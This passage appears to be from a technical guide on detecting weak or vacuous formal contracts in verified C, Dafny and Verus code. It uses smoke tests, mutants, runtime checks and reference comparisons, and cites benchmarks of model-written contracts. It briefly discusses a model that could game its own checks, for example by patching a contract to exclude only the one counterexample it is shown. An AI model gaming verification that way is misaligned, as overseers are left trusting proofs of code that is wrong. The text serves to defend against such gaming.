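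A call to a function can provide evidence that some input satisfies its precondition, which a smoke test does not. If WP proves that a call with the array [5, 3, 7] meets the precondition of `max_of`, then at least one such input exists. The caller's own assumptions must be consistent, however, because WP could also prove this from contradictory axioms.

### Smoke tests on a smart-card program

Blanchard and colleagues report on the use of smoke tests at Thales, a company that verified a JavaCard virtual machine, the program that runs applications on a smart card. The virtual machine has just over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of ACSL specification. The project earned a certificate at EAL7, the highest assurance level in the Common Criteria scheme for certifying security products.

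With more than four lines of ACSL for every line of C, nobody could rely on spotting a contradiction by eye. WP generated over 80,000 proof obligations, which took more than 4 hours on a PC with a 12-core processor. The smoke tests added about 20 minutes, or 8%. There were 2,350 of them:

| What the test covers | Smoke tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| preconditions | 363 | 0 |
| `assumes` clauses of behaviors | 150 | 0 |
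| calls | 732 | 0 |
| unreachable code | 1,089 | 37 |
| loop invariants | 16 | 0 |

The team judged all 37 failures spurious. The code was unreachable because of assumptions the team had deliberately made about this version of the program, and marking it with `assert \false` would have removed the warnings. These figures describe the finished specification, so they don't show how many real contradictions the tests exposed earlier. Blanchard and colleagues write that the tests guided the early stages of the work, especially when the team introduced assumptions to limit which code it analysed, but they give no count. The case is therefore better evidence about how much effort smoke tests take than about how much they catch.

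The time limit can also affect how many unreachable points the tests find. With the default limit of 2 seconds per test, simple control-flow analysis found 7 of the 37 unreachable points, WP's simplifier Qed found 24, and the solver Alt-Ergo found the other 6. When the team lowered the limit to 1 second, Alt-Ergo found only one of its six, and the other five tests passed. Limits of 3, 5 and 10 seconds found no more. Two seconds seems to have been enough for this program on this machine, but an author with a slower machine could see fewer failed tests from the same contradictory contract. A reviewer who reruns the tests should raise the limit once to see whether any more fail.

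Engineers on such projects usually turn off smoke tests while they write specifications and debug proofs, and turn them back on for nightly builds and the final run. The same schedule would work for a model that repairs its own annotations, as long as the model can't control the final run.

### Postconditions that always hold

Smoke tests don't detect a postcondition that is missing or always true, because it contradicts nothing. Deleting both `ensures` clauses of `max_of` leaves the assumptions as consistent as before and gives WP two fewer goals to prove.

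Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, check for both kinds of vacuous contract in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. For a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q, they ask the verifier to prove two statements:

> False precondition: P ≡ false
>
> True postcondition: Q ≡ true

The sign ≡ means that the two sides agree for all values of the inputs and outputs. Proving either statement shows that the contract is vacuous. A failed or unfinished proof attempt doesn't show whether the contract is vacuous, for the same reason that a passed smoke test doesn't.

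In ACSL, a reviewer can write both tests for `max_of` as small functions:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1)); */
void false_precondition(int *a, int n)
{
  //@ check \false;
  return;
}

void true_postcondition(int *a, int n, int r)
{
  /*@ check (\forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= r)
         && (\exists integer i; 0 <= i < n && a[i] == r); */
  return;
}
```

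The false-precondition test checks the same thing as WP's smoke test at the entry of `max_of`, so `-wp-smoke-tests` already covers it. In the true-postcondition test, the parameter `r` replaces `\result`. The test omits the body of `max_of`, so `r can be any `int`. If WP proved the check, every possible return value would satisfy the postcondition. WP can't prove it for the full contract, because the array [5] with `r` equal to 0 is a counterexample.

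These are the results to expect for the full contract of `max_of` and its three degraded versions:

| Contract | False-precondition test | True-postcondition test |
|---|---|---|
| Full | not proved | not proved |
| "Is an element" dropped | not proved | not proved |
| Range and frame only | not proved | proved |
| Contradictory precondition | proved | not proved |

The contract without "is an element" passes both tests because it is weak but not vacuous. The contract with only range and frame clauses fails the true-postcondition test, although its frame clause still excludes some code. In C, a proof of this test therefore means that the `ensures` clauses exclude nothing, not that the whole contract is vacuous.

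`r` should be a C parameter of type `int`, as above. If the reviewer wrote "for every `integer` r", the range clause would fail the test for the wrong reason, because ACSL's `integer` type has no upper or lower limit. A function that changes memory needs one more step, since its final memory must be arbitrary too. For a sorting function, the reviewer can declare an external function with the clause `assigns a[0 .. n-1]` and no postcondition, call it, and put the check after the call. WP must then prove the check for any new contents of the array.

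Wang, Jiang and colleagues do not assume P when they test Q, so that a false precondition can't make the postcondition look trivial. But some clauses are empty only because of the precondition. Suppose `max_of` requires `n > 0` and its only postcondition is this:

```c
ensures n <= 0 ==> \result == 0;
```

No legal call has `n <= 0`, so the clause never constrains the result. WP still fails to prove it in the true-postcondition test, because it is false when `n` is 0 and `r` is 1. If the reviewer copies the `requires` clauses of `max_of` onto `true_postcondition`, WP should prove the check, showing that the clause is empty. That version is misleading when the precondition is contradictory, so the reviewer should test the precondition first.

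Hardware engineers have long studied this fault in model checking, which explores a system's possible states. For example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds vacuously in a design that never sends a request. To detect it, engineers replace part of the property with "true" and then with "false". If the property holds both times, that part had no effect. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to discard vacuous security properties that language models write for chip designs.

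Applying the true-postcondition test to each `ensures` clause separately finds padding such as `\result == \result`, which a test of the whole postcondition misses if any other clause has content. It still misses some shell-only contracts. For example, a search function's contract might guarantee only that the result lies between −1 and n − 1. The test doesn't flag this clause, because an arbitrary integer can violate it, but the clause doesn't relate the result to the value the user wanted to find. Wang and Sun handle such cases with fixed rules about which kinds of clause count as task-specific.

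Strictly vacuous contracts may be fairly rare when a model is told to write a contract, since Wang, Jiang and colleagues proved one of their two statements for only 104 of 7,081 accepted Verus programs. They are much more common when nobody asks for a contract.

### Ninety-nine percent verified

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a verification rate can look impressive when there is almost nothing to verify. They reproduced a system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a Dafny program, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each problem in three collections. HumanEval has 164 short exercises, and the other two contain programming-contest-style problems.

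| Collection | Programs | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that pass the binding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause. Dafny had still checked that they were well formed and that they terminated, among other things, but not that they computed what the exercise asked for.

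The prompt never asked for postconditions, so their absence isn't evidence that the model avoids them. Vempaty and colleagues copied the original system's example prompt word for word. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements that compare results with expected values. Dafny assumes these statements during verification, much as WP assumes an `admit`, and the program checks them only when it runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the metric and not the system. They consider the prompt a plausible cause of the missing postconditions, but they didn't confirm this by running the same tasks with a prompt that asks for contracts.

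Of the 1,640 programs, 92.6% passed the ordinary HumanEval tests. On a stricter set of tests, 77.4% passed and 370 programs failed. Dafny had rejected only 15 programs, so at least 355 of the 1,625 "verified" programs failed the stricter tests.

On HumanEval, programs with a postcondition (an `ensures` clause) passed the tests 14 percentage points less often than those without one, and the other two collections showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so these gaps don't show that writing them made the code worse.

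A missing postcondition would leave the verifier even less to check in C than in Dafny, because WP, unlike Dafny, does not check for out-of-range array accesses by default. Anyone reporting a high count of proved functions should therefore also report how many of them have an `ensures` clause. A short script can count these without running a prover.

### The binding check and its mistakes

The last column of the table reports a stricter test that Vempaty and colleagues devised for systems that keep the specification and the implementation in separate files. The specification file defines named predicates and functions, such as `MaxCorrect` for "this is the maximum". The binding check tests whether the contract in the implementation file uses any of them. Write E₁, …, Eₖ for the method's `ensures` clauses, and S for the specification file. The method passes if:

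> k ≥ 1, and some clause Eᵢ mentions a predicate or function defined in S

The check only reads the program's syntax, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. It catches a fault that a quick reading might miss, where a model carefully defines `MaxCorrect` but never uses it in the contract.

But a postcondition can be complete without using a separately defined name. An ACSL version of the binding check would reject the full contract of `max_of`, because its two `ensures` clauses state the condition directly. On HumanEval, 3.4% of the accepted programs had postconditions that failed the check, and some of those postconditions may have been good. The 1.9% is therefore not an estimate of how many contracts had useful content, and the 94.7% without any postcondition is the more reliable figure.

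The check also accepts a predicate that has the right name and the wrong definition. Vempaty and colleagues use the maximum of an array as their example, which in ACSL would look like this:

```c
/*@ predicate is_max(int *a, integer n, integer r) = r >= 0; */

/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  is_max(a, n, \result); */
int max_of(int *a, int n) { return 0; }
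```

The contract mentions `is_max`, so it passes the binding check. It also passes the smoke tests, and it passes the true-postcondition test because a negative result would violate it. Yet the function returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. A reviewer has to read the definition of `is_max` or try it on a wrong answer to see the problem.

Vempaty and colleagues built the binding check into their own system, VCG, which also uses Dafny. Before they added it, about 27% of the components accepted by Dafny failed the check, though they say they would need the original records to confirm this estimate. Afterwards, VCG rejected any component that failed, so all 18,008 components it delivered as verified had passed. AxDafny, another system from 2026, combines similar tests for missing and trivially true postconditions with a language model that looks for other tricks.

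To test whether programs that passed the check were correct, Vempaty and colleagues had VCG translate its Dafny programs into Rust and ran the translations on hidden tests. They counted only programs in which every component had a proof and had passed the binding check. On MBPP-Rust, a collection of 208 programming problems, 124 of 1,080 such programs (11.48%) failed the tests. On the 687 LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

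Dafny had proved that each component met its contract, so a weak contract is one likely cause of these failures. The translation into Rust, the code that connected the program to the tests, or the tests themselves could also be wrong. C code verified with Frama-C needs no such translation, so when a proved C function fails a correct test on an input that its precondition allows, the remaining possible causes are the contract, the assumptions behind the proof, and the tools.

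## Testing a contract with wrong programs and wrong outputs

Some of the proved programs from Vempaty and colleagues gave wrong answers on hidden tests. If a proved function's contract allows a wrong output for the given input, the contract is too weak, whatever else may also be wrong. A reviewer can look for this weakness before such a failure occurs by deliberately writing wrong programs and wrong outputs and checking which ones the contract allows. Unlike the checks for vacuous contracts, this requires knowing enough about the requirement to tell that a program or output is wrong.

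### Mutants of `max_of`

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as `<` in place of `>`. Programmers have long used mutants to assess test suites. If a wrong mutant still passes every test, the suite has a gap. To assess a contract, the reviewer runs the verifier on the mutant instead of running the tests. A mutant "survives" if the verifier accepts it.

The table shows five mutants of `max_of` and the verdict each contract implies for each one. The third weakened contract, which is new here, keeps the clause requiring the result to be an element of the array but drops the clause requiring that no element be larger.

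| Change to the correct loop | What the mutant returns | Full contract | "Is an element" dropped | "None is larger" dropped | Range and frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return m` becomes `return INT_MAX` | `INT_MAX` | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | the smallest element | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `i < n` becomes `i < n - 1` | the largest element, ignoring the last one if n > 1 | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
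| `m = a[i]` becomes `m = i` | often an index | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | the largest element | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Different mutants expose different gaps, so a reviewer who tried only `m = i`, which three of the four contracts reject, might conclude that those three were adequate.

The last mutant is an equivalent mutant. When `a[i]` equals `m`, it overwrites `m` with the same value, so it always returns what the original returns. Every contract that accepts the original should accept this mutant too, so its survival doesn't show that the contract is too weak. No algorithm can recognise all equivalent mutants, but running the mutant and the original on the same inputs can rule out equivalence if their outputs ever differ. A mutant that isn't equivalent may still be correct. For example, if a search function may return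 any position where a value occurs, a mutant can correctly return the last position instead of the first.

### Rejections caused by old loop invariants

The verdicts in the table assume that each mutant has loop annotations that suit it. In practice a mutant inherits the annotations of the original, and WP has to prove those as well as the contract. This can make a contract look stronger than it is.

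Without "is an element", the contract allows the function to return `INT_MAX`. The first mutant in the table does this by changing only the `return` statement, and it passes because the loop invariants remain true. Changing the first line of the body to `int m = INT_MAX;` instead produces the same behaviour, since no element exceeds `INT_MAX` and the loop never changes `m`. But WP rejects this version because the third loop invariant, that `m` is among the first `i` elements, is false when the loop starts.

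Counting only failed `ensures` clauses leads to the opposite mistake. Under the full contract, the mutant with `a[i] < m` breaks the invariant that no earlier element exceeds `m`. WP still assumes that invariant when the loop ends and uses it to prove both `ensures` clauses. The only failed obligation is for the invariant, even though the function returns the wrong element.

A reviewer can settle such cases by running the mutant. On [5, 3, 7], the version with `<` returns 3, which violates the full contract, so the contract itself rules out this mutant. No input makes the version that starts at `INT_MAX` violate the weakened contract. The reviewer can also keep the contract unchanged, write new invariants for the mutant, and run WP again. For the `INT_MAX` mutant, deleting the third invariant is enough to make WP accept the code, which shows that the contract is too weak.

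*DSpec2Test* (Pinto, Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how common this is in Dafny. Of 170 collected mutants that had failed verification, 22 did not compile, and 17 of the other 148 behaved exactly like the original program. Those 17 had no behavioural fault for a contract to detect, so the mutation had probably just broken the proof.

They then tested the remaining 131 mutants with inputs derived from the contracts. Their tool splits a contract into cases. For example, a clause of the form A ==> B gives one case where A is false and one where A and B both hold. The tool adds boundary values, then finds concrete inputs for each case by making Dafny try to prove "false" under the case's assumptions, as a smoke test does, and reading the inputs from the solver's counterexample. The tests exposed 123 of the 131 mutants, counting infinite loops, so most of the rejections in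 this sample were deserved. However, the sample covers only 17 programs, and none of them modify arrays, as C programs often do.

### What MutDafny's survivors revealed

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automatically generates mutants of Dafny programs. Its 40 operators each make one kind of change. Thirty come from mutation tools for other languages, and the other ten come from a search through 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects. For example, if programmers had fixed bugs by replacing one variable with another, an operator reintroduces that kind of mistake.

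The tool made 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. Dafny rejected 64.6% of them and accepted 25.7%, and most of the rest did not compile. The average program's specification rejected 82% of the mutants with a clear verdict. But Amaral and colleagues count loop invariants as part of the specification, so a mutant that breaks only an invariant raises the score. 82% is therefore probably too high as a measure of the contracts alone.

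Of the 30,459 survivors, 19,424 were in code without a postcondition of its own. That left 11,035, too many to read, so Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and examined their 284 survivors by hand:

| Result of the examination | Survivors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed to a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 | 55% |
| Undecided | 50 | 18% |

More than half of the survivors were therefore false leads. The 77 useful ones revealed only five weak specifications, each in a different program. Examining the survivors took one person eight hours, or about 1.6 hours per weak specification.

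All five specifications left out a central requirement. Three were for methods that build a list from two arrays, such as a list of the elements common to both. They required every element in the list to belong there but didn't require the list to be complete, so a method that always returned an empty list would pass. The fourth was for a method that adds up the common divisors of two numbers, and its postcondition required only that the sum be at least as large as every common divisor. The fifth was for a method that inserts a value into a search tree. It required the result to be a valid tree but not to contain the new value, so a method that left the tree unchanged would pass. Language models had written four of the five programs.

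Gaps like these suggest first trying mutants of a C function that return a constant, return an empty result, or leave memory unchanged. This is consistent with the MutDafny data, where replacing an expression with a fixed value produced 15 of the 77 useful survivors, more than any other operator, and using the wrong variable produced 14.

### Running the postcondition itself

Mutation requires code and a fresh proof attempt for each mutant. But a postcondition is just a condition on inputs and outputs, and a reviewer can evaluate it on concrete values without either. Written as an ordinary C function, the two `ensures` clauses of `max_of` become:

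```c
int post_max(const int *a, int n, int r)
{
  int found = 0;
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] > r)  return 0;   /* an element exceeds the result */
    if (a[i] == r) found = 1;  /* the result is an element      */
  }
  return found;
}
```

For the array [5, 3, 7], this returns 1 if `r` is 7 and 0 if `r` is 5 or 9. Without the "is an element" clause, the function would not need `found` and would accept 9, and that one pair of input and output proves the contract too weak. The same array shows that the previous section's contract, which defines `is_max` as `r >= 0`, is also too weak, since it accepts 0.

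*VeriContest* used this method to check its own benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems with contracts for the Rust verifier Verus. Its tool, Post2Exe, turns a Verus postcondition into a Rust function like the one above. To get wrong outputs, the paper used a language model to write five plausible but flawed versions of each program, and kept those that passed some but not all of the ordinary tests. It got more wrong outputs from an automatic mutation tool and by altering correct outputs directly. The average problem has 246 correct input-output pairs and 2,255 wrong ones.

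Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions. It found 60 that accepted at least one wrong output, even though human experts had reviewed the contracts when the team built the benchmark. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a value in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the value is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or nonnegative, and it accepted [−9, −8]. In C, a caller that relied on such a contract could read memory before the start of the array.

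Models were much worse at writing these contracts than at writing the code. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, wrote correct code from the description for 97.51% of the problems and a correct contract for 57.16%. Claude Opus 4.7 came second on contracts, with 27.24%. These scores are from May 2026, and newer models may write better contracts. They are certainly better at proofs, for which *VeriContest* reported a best score of 13.82%. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved that all 1,007 programs in the paper's version of the benchmark met their contracts, using a translation of the code and contracts into Lean. The median cost was $1.20 per proof.

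Serbanuta and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to check that their translated contracts meant the same as the originals, but the tests could settle only 658 of the 1,007. In 134 of the others, a quantifier ranged over values that the check could not enumerate, and in 169 the tests could not finish. An AI agent reviewed samples of the 134 and all of the 169, and found no contract that the translation had weakened.

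### Wrong outputs from programming contests

A wrong output is most useful when it is nearly right. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes such outputs from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's solution by submitting an input that makes it fail. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should exclude it. If the input is valid and the solution answers it wrongly, the postcondition should exclude that answer for that input.

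They use the tests to check a contract in four ways:

| Test | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed input | precondition accepts | The precondition is too strong, so a proof leaves this input uncovered |
| A forbidden input | precondition rejects | The precondition is too weak, and correct code may be impossible to prove |
| A right output | postcondition accepts | The postcondition is too strong, and correct code may fail verification |
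| A wrong output | postcondition rejects | The postcondition is too weak, and wrong code may pass |

An overseer who already has an accepted proof should worry most about errors on allowed inputs and wrong outputs, since those let bad code through.

The benchmark has 581 problems. An AI agent gets the problem statement, access to Verus, and three sample tests, none of which has a wrong output or a forbidden input. After the agent submits a contract, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the contract accepts or rejects each hidden test. If Verus can't prove either, the evaluator compiles the contract to Rust and runs it.

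| Model | Passes all allowed inputs and right outputs | Passes all four kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5% on all four kinds. GPT-5.3-Codex's score dropped the most when the tests included things to reject. Of its contracts that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they should have rejected.

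One of those contracts was for a problem that asks for the integers from l to r to be grouped into pairs with no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only required at least one number in each pair to be odd. That is necessary, because two even numbers share the divisor 2, but it isn't sufficient. A hack with the range 3 to 6 had produced the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), and the postcondition accepted them although 3 divides both 3 and 6. Another problem asks for four sticks that form the best rectangle by a certain formula. The same model defined a helper that compared two rectangles by that formula but never used it, so the contract accepted any rectangle the sticks could form.

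These mistakes did not always come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty contract and they could test its code. The model solved 153 of them correctly in Python.

GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own contracts by reading them. It approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test (26%), and flagged problems in 26 of the 336 that passed every test. A model's review of a contract is therefore a poor substitute for testing it, at least when the same model wrote the contract.

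### Scores that fall as the tests improve

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean. Its evaluator compares a model's contract with a reference contract. It first tries to prove that one implies the other, which would cover all inputs, and uses tests when the proof attempt is inconclusive. The median task had 5 tests that a contract should accept and 12 that it should reject. The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o3, wrote an adequate contract for 52.3% of the tasks. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 68.78% on the same tests.

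*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then expanded the tests more than 83-fold, and GPT-5.5's score fell to 44.44%. So over a third of its apparent successes depended on the original tests being few or easy.

To produce the new wrong outputs, Bai and colleagues had several models write contracts for the tasks, then had a stronger model write programs that satisfied those contracts while doing the wrong thing. They kept an output only if it differed from the reference answer and one of the flawed contracts accepted it. An overseer could do the same for a single C function by asking a second model for a wrong body that WP will accept under the frozen contract. If a task has several right answers, though, an output that differs from the reference may not be wrong.

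Reference contracts can fail such tests too. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports defects in 16 of VERINA's 189 reference contracts, although at least two of the benchmark's creators had reviewed every task by hand. It also reports defects in 18 of the 161 reference contracts in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. Property-based testing, which generates many inputs and checks a stated property on each, found 13 of VERINA's 16 defective contracts in nine minutes. Comparing contracts with the help of an AI prover took about eight hours.

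### Running ACSL clauses with E-ACSL

For C, Frama-C comes with a plug-in called E-ACSL, which compiles annotations into run-time checks. It adds C code that evaluates the precondition when a function starts and the postcondition when it returns, and the program stops with an error message if either is false. To try a wrong output, a reviewer can keep the contract and replace the body with one that returns a chosen value:

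```c
int fake;

/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= \result;
    ensures  \exists integer i; 0 <= i < n && a[i] == \result; */
int max_of(int *a, int n) { return fake; }

int main(void)
{
  int a[3] = {5, 3, 7};
  fake = 9;
  max_of(a, 3);
  return 0;
}
```

This program should stop at the second `ensures` clause. Without that clause, the program should run to the end, which shows that the weakened contract allows 9 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7]. Setting `fake` to 7 checks that the contract accepts the right answer.

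E-ACSL covers only part of ACSL, because some annotations have no executable meaning or would take forever to evaluate:

- A quantifier needs finite bounds. `\forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> ...` turns into a loop, but a quantifier over all integers does not.
- Axioms and lemmas state facts without giving a way to compute anything. The same goes for a logic function that only axioms define. A predicate with a direct definition, like `is_max`, is fine.
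- No finite run can check that a function always terminates.
- E-ACSL has traditionally skipped `assigns` clauses with a warning. A reviewer who wants to test the frame can copy the array before the call and compare it afterwards.

A clause that E-ACSL skips can't reject anything, so a reviewer who overlooks the warning might think the contract accepts an output that the skipped clause excludes.

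WP can sometimes do the same test without running any code, and for more outputs at once. If it proves `check r == 7` in the earlier caller that passes [5, 3, 7] to `max_of`, and the assumptions are consistent, the contract excludes every wrong answer for that array, not just 9. WP can also use axioms for this. But if the proof fails, the reviewer doesn't know whether the contract is too weak or the prover failed to find a proof that exists. A run with E-ACSL can help in that case.

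### Weak contracts inside a program

A failed proof in a caller can be a sign that the contract of a function it calls, or a loop invariant, is too weak. In 2016, Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues described a way to distinguish these cases from an ordinary bug and built it into a Frama-C tool called STADY. STADY uses PathCrawler to generate test inputs that make the program follow different paths.

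STADY first runs the real program with its annotations as run-time checks. If a check fails, the code and its contract are inconsistent, and the failing input shows where. If none fails, the tool replaces a function call with code that picks arbitrary values for the result and for every location in the callee's `assigns` clause, keeping only values that satisfy the callee's postcondition. The caller is then tested against any behaviour the contract permits, including behaviour the real callee never produces. If a check now fails, the callee's contract is too weak for this caller.

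In the caller that ends in `check r == 7`, the real `max_of` returns 7 and the check passes. If the contract lacks the "is an element" clause, the replacement may also return 9. The check then fails, and the author can see that the contract allows 9 as a wrong output.

Loops work the same way. The tool replaces the loop with arbitrary values for the variables in `loop assigns`, subject to the invariants and the condition that ends the loop. If `max_of` lacks its third invariant, `m` can be 100 after the loop, the same state that defeats WP's proof for [5, 3, 7]. The postcondition then fails even though the real function returns 7, so the fault is in the invariants, not the code.

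If neither kind of test fails and the tests have covered every path, the prover is probably the problem. If coverage is incomplete, the cause remains unknown. VeriGen-C gets its diagnosis from another model call, whereas these tests would give a model that repairs its own proofs concrete evidence for one. But because the tests rely on callers, they can't assess the contract of the outermost function.

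### When every wrong example fails

If a contract accepts a wrong output for an allowed input, the contract is too weak. Rejecting wrong programs and outputs doesn't prove that a contract is strong enough, because a reviewer can try only some of them. Suppose both `ensures` clauses of `max_of` apply only when `n <= 1000`. This contract rejects all four wrong mutants in the table at the start of this section, and every wrong output for arrays of up to 1,000 elements. But it accepts a body that is correct for those arrays and returns 0 for longer ones.

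More tests help, but with diminishing returns. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what their scores would have been with fewer tests, and found that the scores levelled off after roughly 25 to 50 tests of each kind. This shows only that more tests from the same source would find little. Tests from another source can find more, and VERINA's scores dropped when the new tests came from programs designed to exploit weak contracts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, who also run contracts on input-output pairs in *VerusEval*, therefore call the results finite-sample evidence.

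The sample is even weaker evidence if the contract's author can see it. If a model is shown that its contract accepts 9 for [5, 3, 7], it could add a clause that excludes only that case. The reviewer should therefore choose the wrong programs and outputs after freezing the contract, and choose new ones whenever the contract changes.

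## Comparing a contract with a reference or with the requirement

A prover can compare two contracts on all inputs, while tests can try only some. The comparison requires a reference contract, which is one that someone accepts as a correct statement of the requirement.

### Four implications

Here (P, Q) is the generated contract and (P₀, Q₀) is the reference. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues split the comparison into four implications and try to prove each one with the verifier. The examples in the table are for `max_of`.

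| Implication | What it means if the implication is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The generated precondition excludes inputs that the reference allows | The generated contract adds `requires n <= 2`, which excludes [5, 3, 7] |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | The generated postcondition allows results that the reference forbids | The generated contract lacks "is an element", so it allows 9 for [5, 3, 7] |
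| P ⇒ P₀ | The generated precondition allows inputs that the reference excludes | The generated contract lacks `requires n > 0` |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | The generated postcondition guarantees more than the reference | The reference lacks "is an element", but the generated contract has it |

An overseer with an accepted proof should care most about whether P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀ hold. These are the conditions of the rule of consequence, with the reference (P₀, Q₀) in place of (P′, Q′). If both hold, any code that meets the generated contract also meets the reference. The frame clause needs a separate comparison. The generated `assigns` list may name only locations that the reference's list also covers.

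If only P ⇒ P₀ or Q₀ ⇒ Q is false, the accepted code does more than the reference requires, which is often harmless. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives an example in Dafny. The request for the function `MaxDistEqual` specified a nonempty array, but the model left that condition out of the precondition. The code handled empty arrays safely, so the contract covered an extra case.

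For the `max_of` contract that omits the "is an element" condition, three of the implications hold, because the preconditions are identical and Q₀ is Q with one more condition. But Q ⇒ Q₀ is false, since the result 9 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies Q and violates Q₀.

A reviewer can state this implication as an ACSL lemma:

```c
/*@ predicate Q{L}(int *a, integer n, integer r) =
      \forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= r;

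    predicate Q0{L}(int *a, integer n, integer r) =
      Q{L}(a, n, r) && (\exists integer i; 0 <= i < n && a[i] == r);

    lemma at_least_as_strong{L}:
      \forall int *a, integer n, int r;
        n > 0 ==> Q{L}(a, n, r) ==> Q0{L}(a, n, r);
*/
```

The label `L` stands for the memory state in which the predicates read the array. A function that changes memory needs two labels, one for the state before the call and one for the state after. The lemma should go in its own file, because WP may use a lemma to prove other goals even if it hasn't proved the lemma.

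WP should fail to prove this lemma, but an unproved obligation isn't necessarily false. Suppose the reference specifies that a function returns n(n + 1)/2, and the generated contract defines the result recursively as the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The two are equivalent, but proving this takes induction, which SMT solvers rarely attempt unaided. For `max_of`, the result 9 for [5, 3, 7] shows that the lemma is false.

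A proof can also fail because of inputs that neither contract allows. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compare Q with Q₀ on all inputs, without assuming the preconditions. One generated contract for a function that returns the smallest element failed Q ⇒ Q₀ only because the comparison included empty arrays. The condition `n > 0` in the lemma above prevents this. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, avoid the problem for C contracts by combining the clauses into one statement:

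> (P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (P₀ ⇒ Q₀), for all inputs and outputs

Their tool tests this in both directions and returns a concrete input and output when it finds a difference. It could not handle about 40% of the comparisons in their experiment because the postconditions used quantifiers or read memory through pointers; the contract of `max_of` does both.

An overseer who has a reference for the function can usually skip this comparison and have WP check the code against the reference. The comparison is more useful for measuring how well a model writes contracts before anyone relies on the model for functions that have no reference.

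### What VerusEval found

Wang, Jiang and colleagues used it for that purpose in October 2026, with Verus and Rust. They took 762 tasks, each with a reference implementation and a reference contract, and ran four systems that generate contracts and proofs. With five models, and with or without worked examples in the prompt, this produced 13,716 programs. Verus accepted 7,134, and 7,081 of those contained the function that the task asked for. Three checks then looked for problems in the contracts:

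| Result for the 7,081 accepted programs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verus proved the contract vacuous | 104 | 1.5% |
| The contract failed an input-output case | 1,672 | 23.6% |
| Verus failed to prove at least one of the four implications | 3,765 | 53.2% |
| At least one of these problems | 3,790 | 53.5% |
| All three checks finished without a problem | 2,995 | 42.3% |

In the remaining 296, no check found a problem, but at least one check didn't finish. Nearly all the vacuous contracts had a postcondition that always held. About 1.4% of the accepted programs had this problem, and only about 0.1% had an impossible precondition.

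The 42.3% figure underestimates how many contracts an overseer could rely on. More than half of the 3,790 flagged programs were flagged only because a proof attempt failed, and many of the others may guarantee more than the reference does. Verus proved both P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀ for 69% of the accepted programs, so if their references are right, those programs do what the tasks required.

Passing the input-output cases was weak evidence that a contract matched its reference. Of the 4,749 accepted programs that passed every available case, Verus proved 3,000 (63.2%) equivalent to the reference and 78.7% at least as strong. To see what the cases could miss, Wang, Jiang and colleagues weakened the postconditions of contracts known to be equivalent to their references. The cases exposed 334 of the 415 weakened contracts. Most of the others went undetected because the suite had no wrong output that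 the weakened contract accepted and the original rejected.

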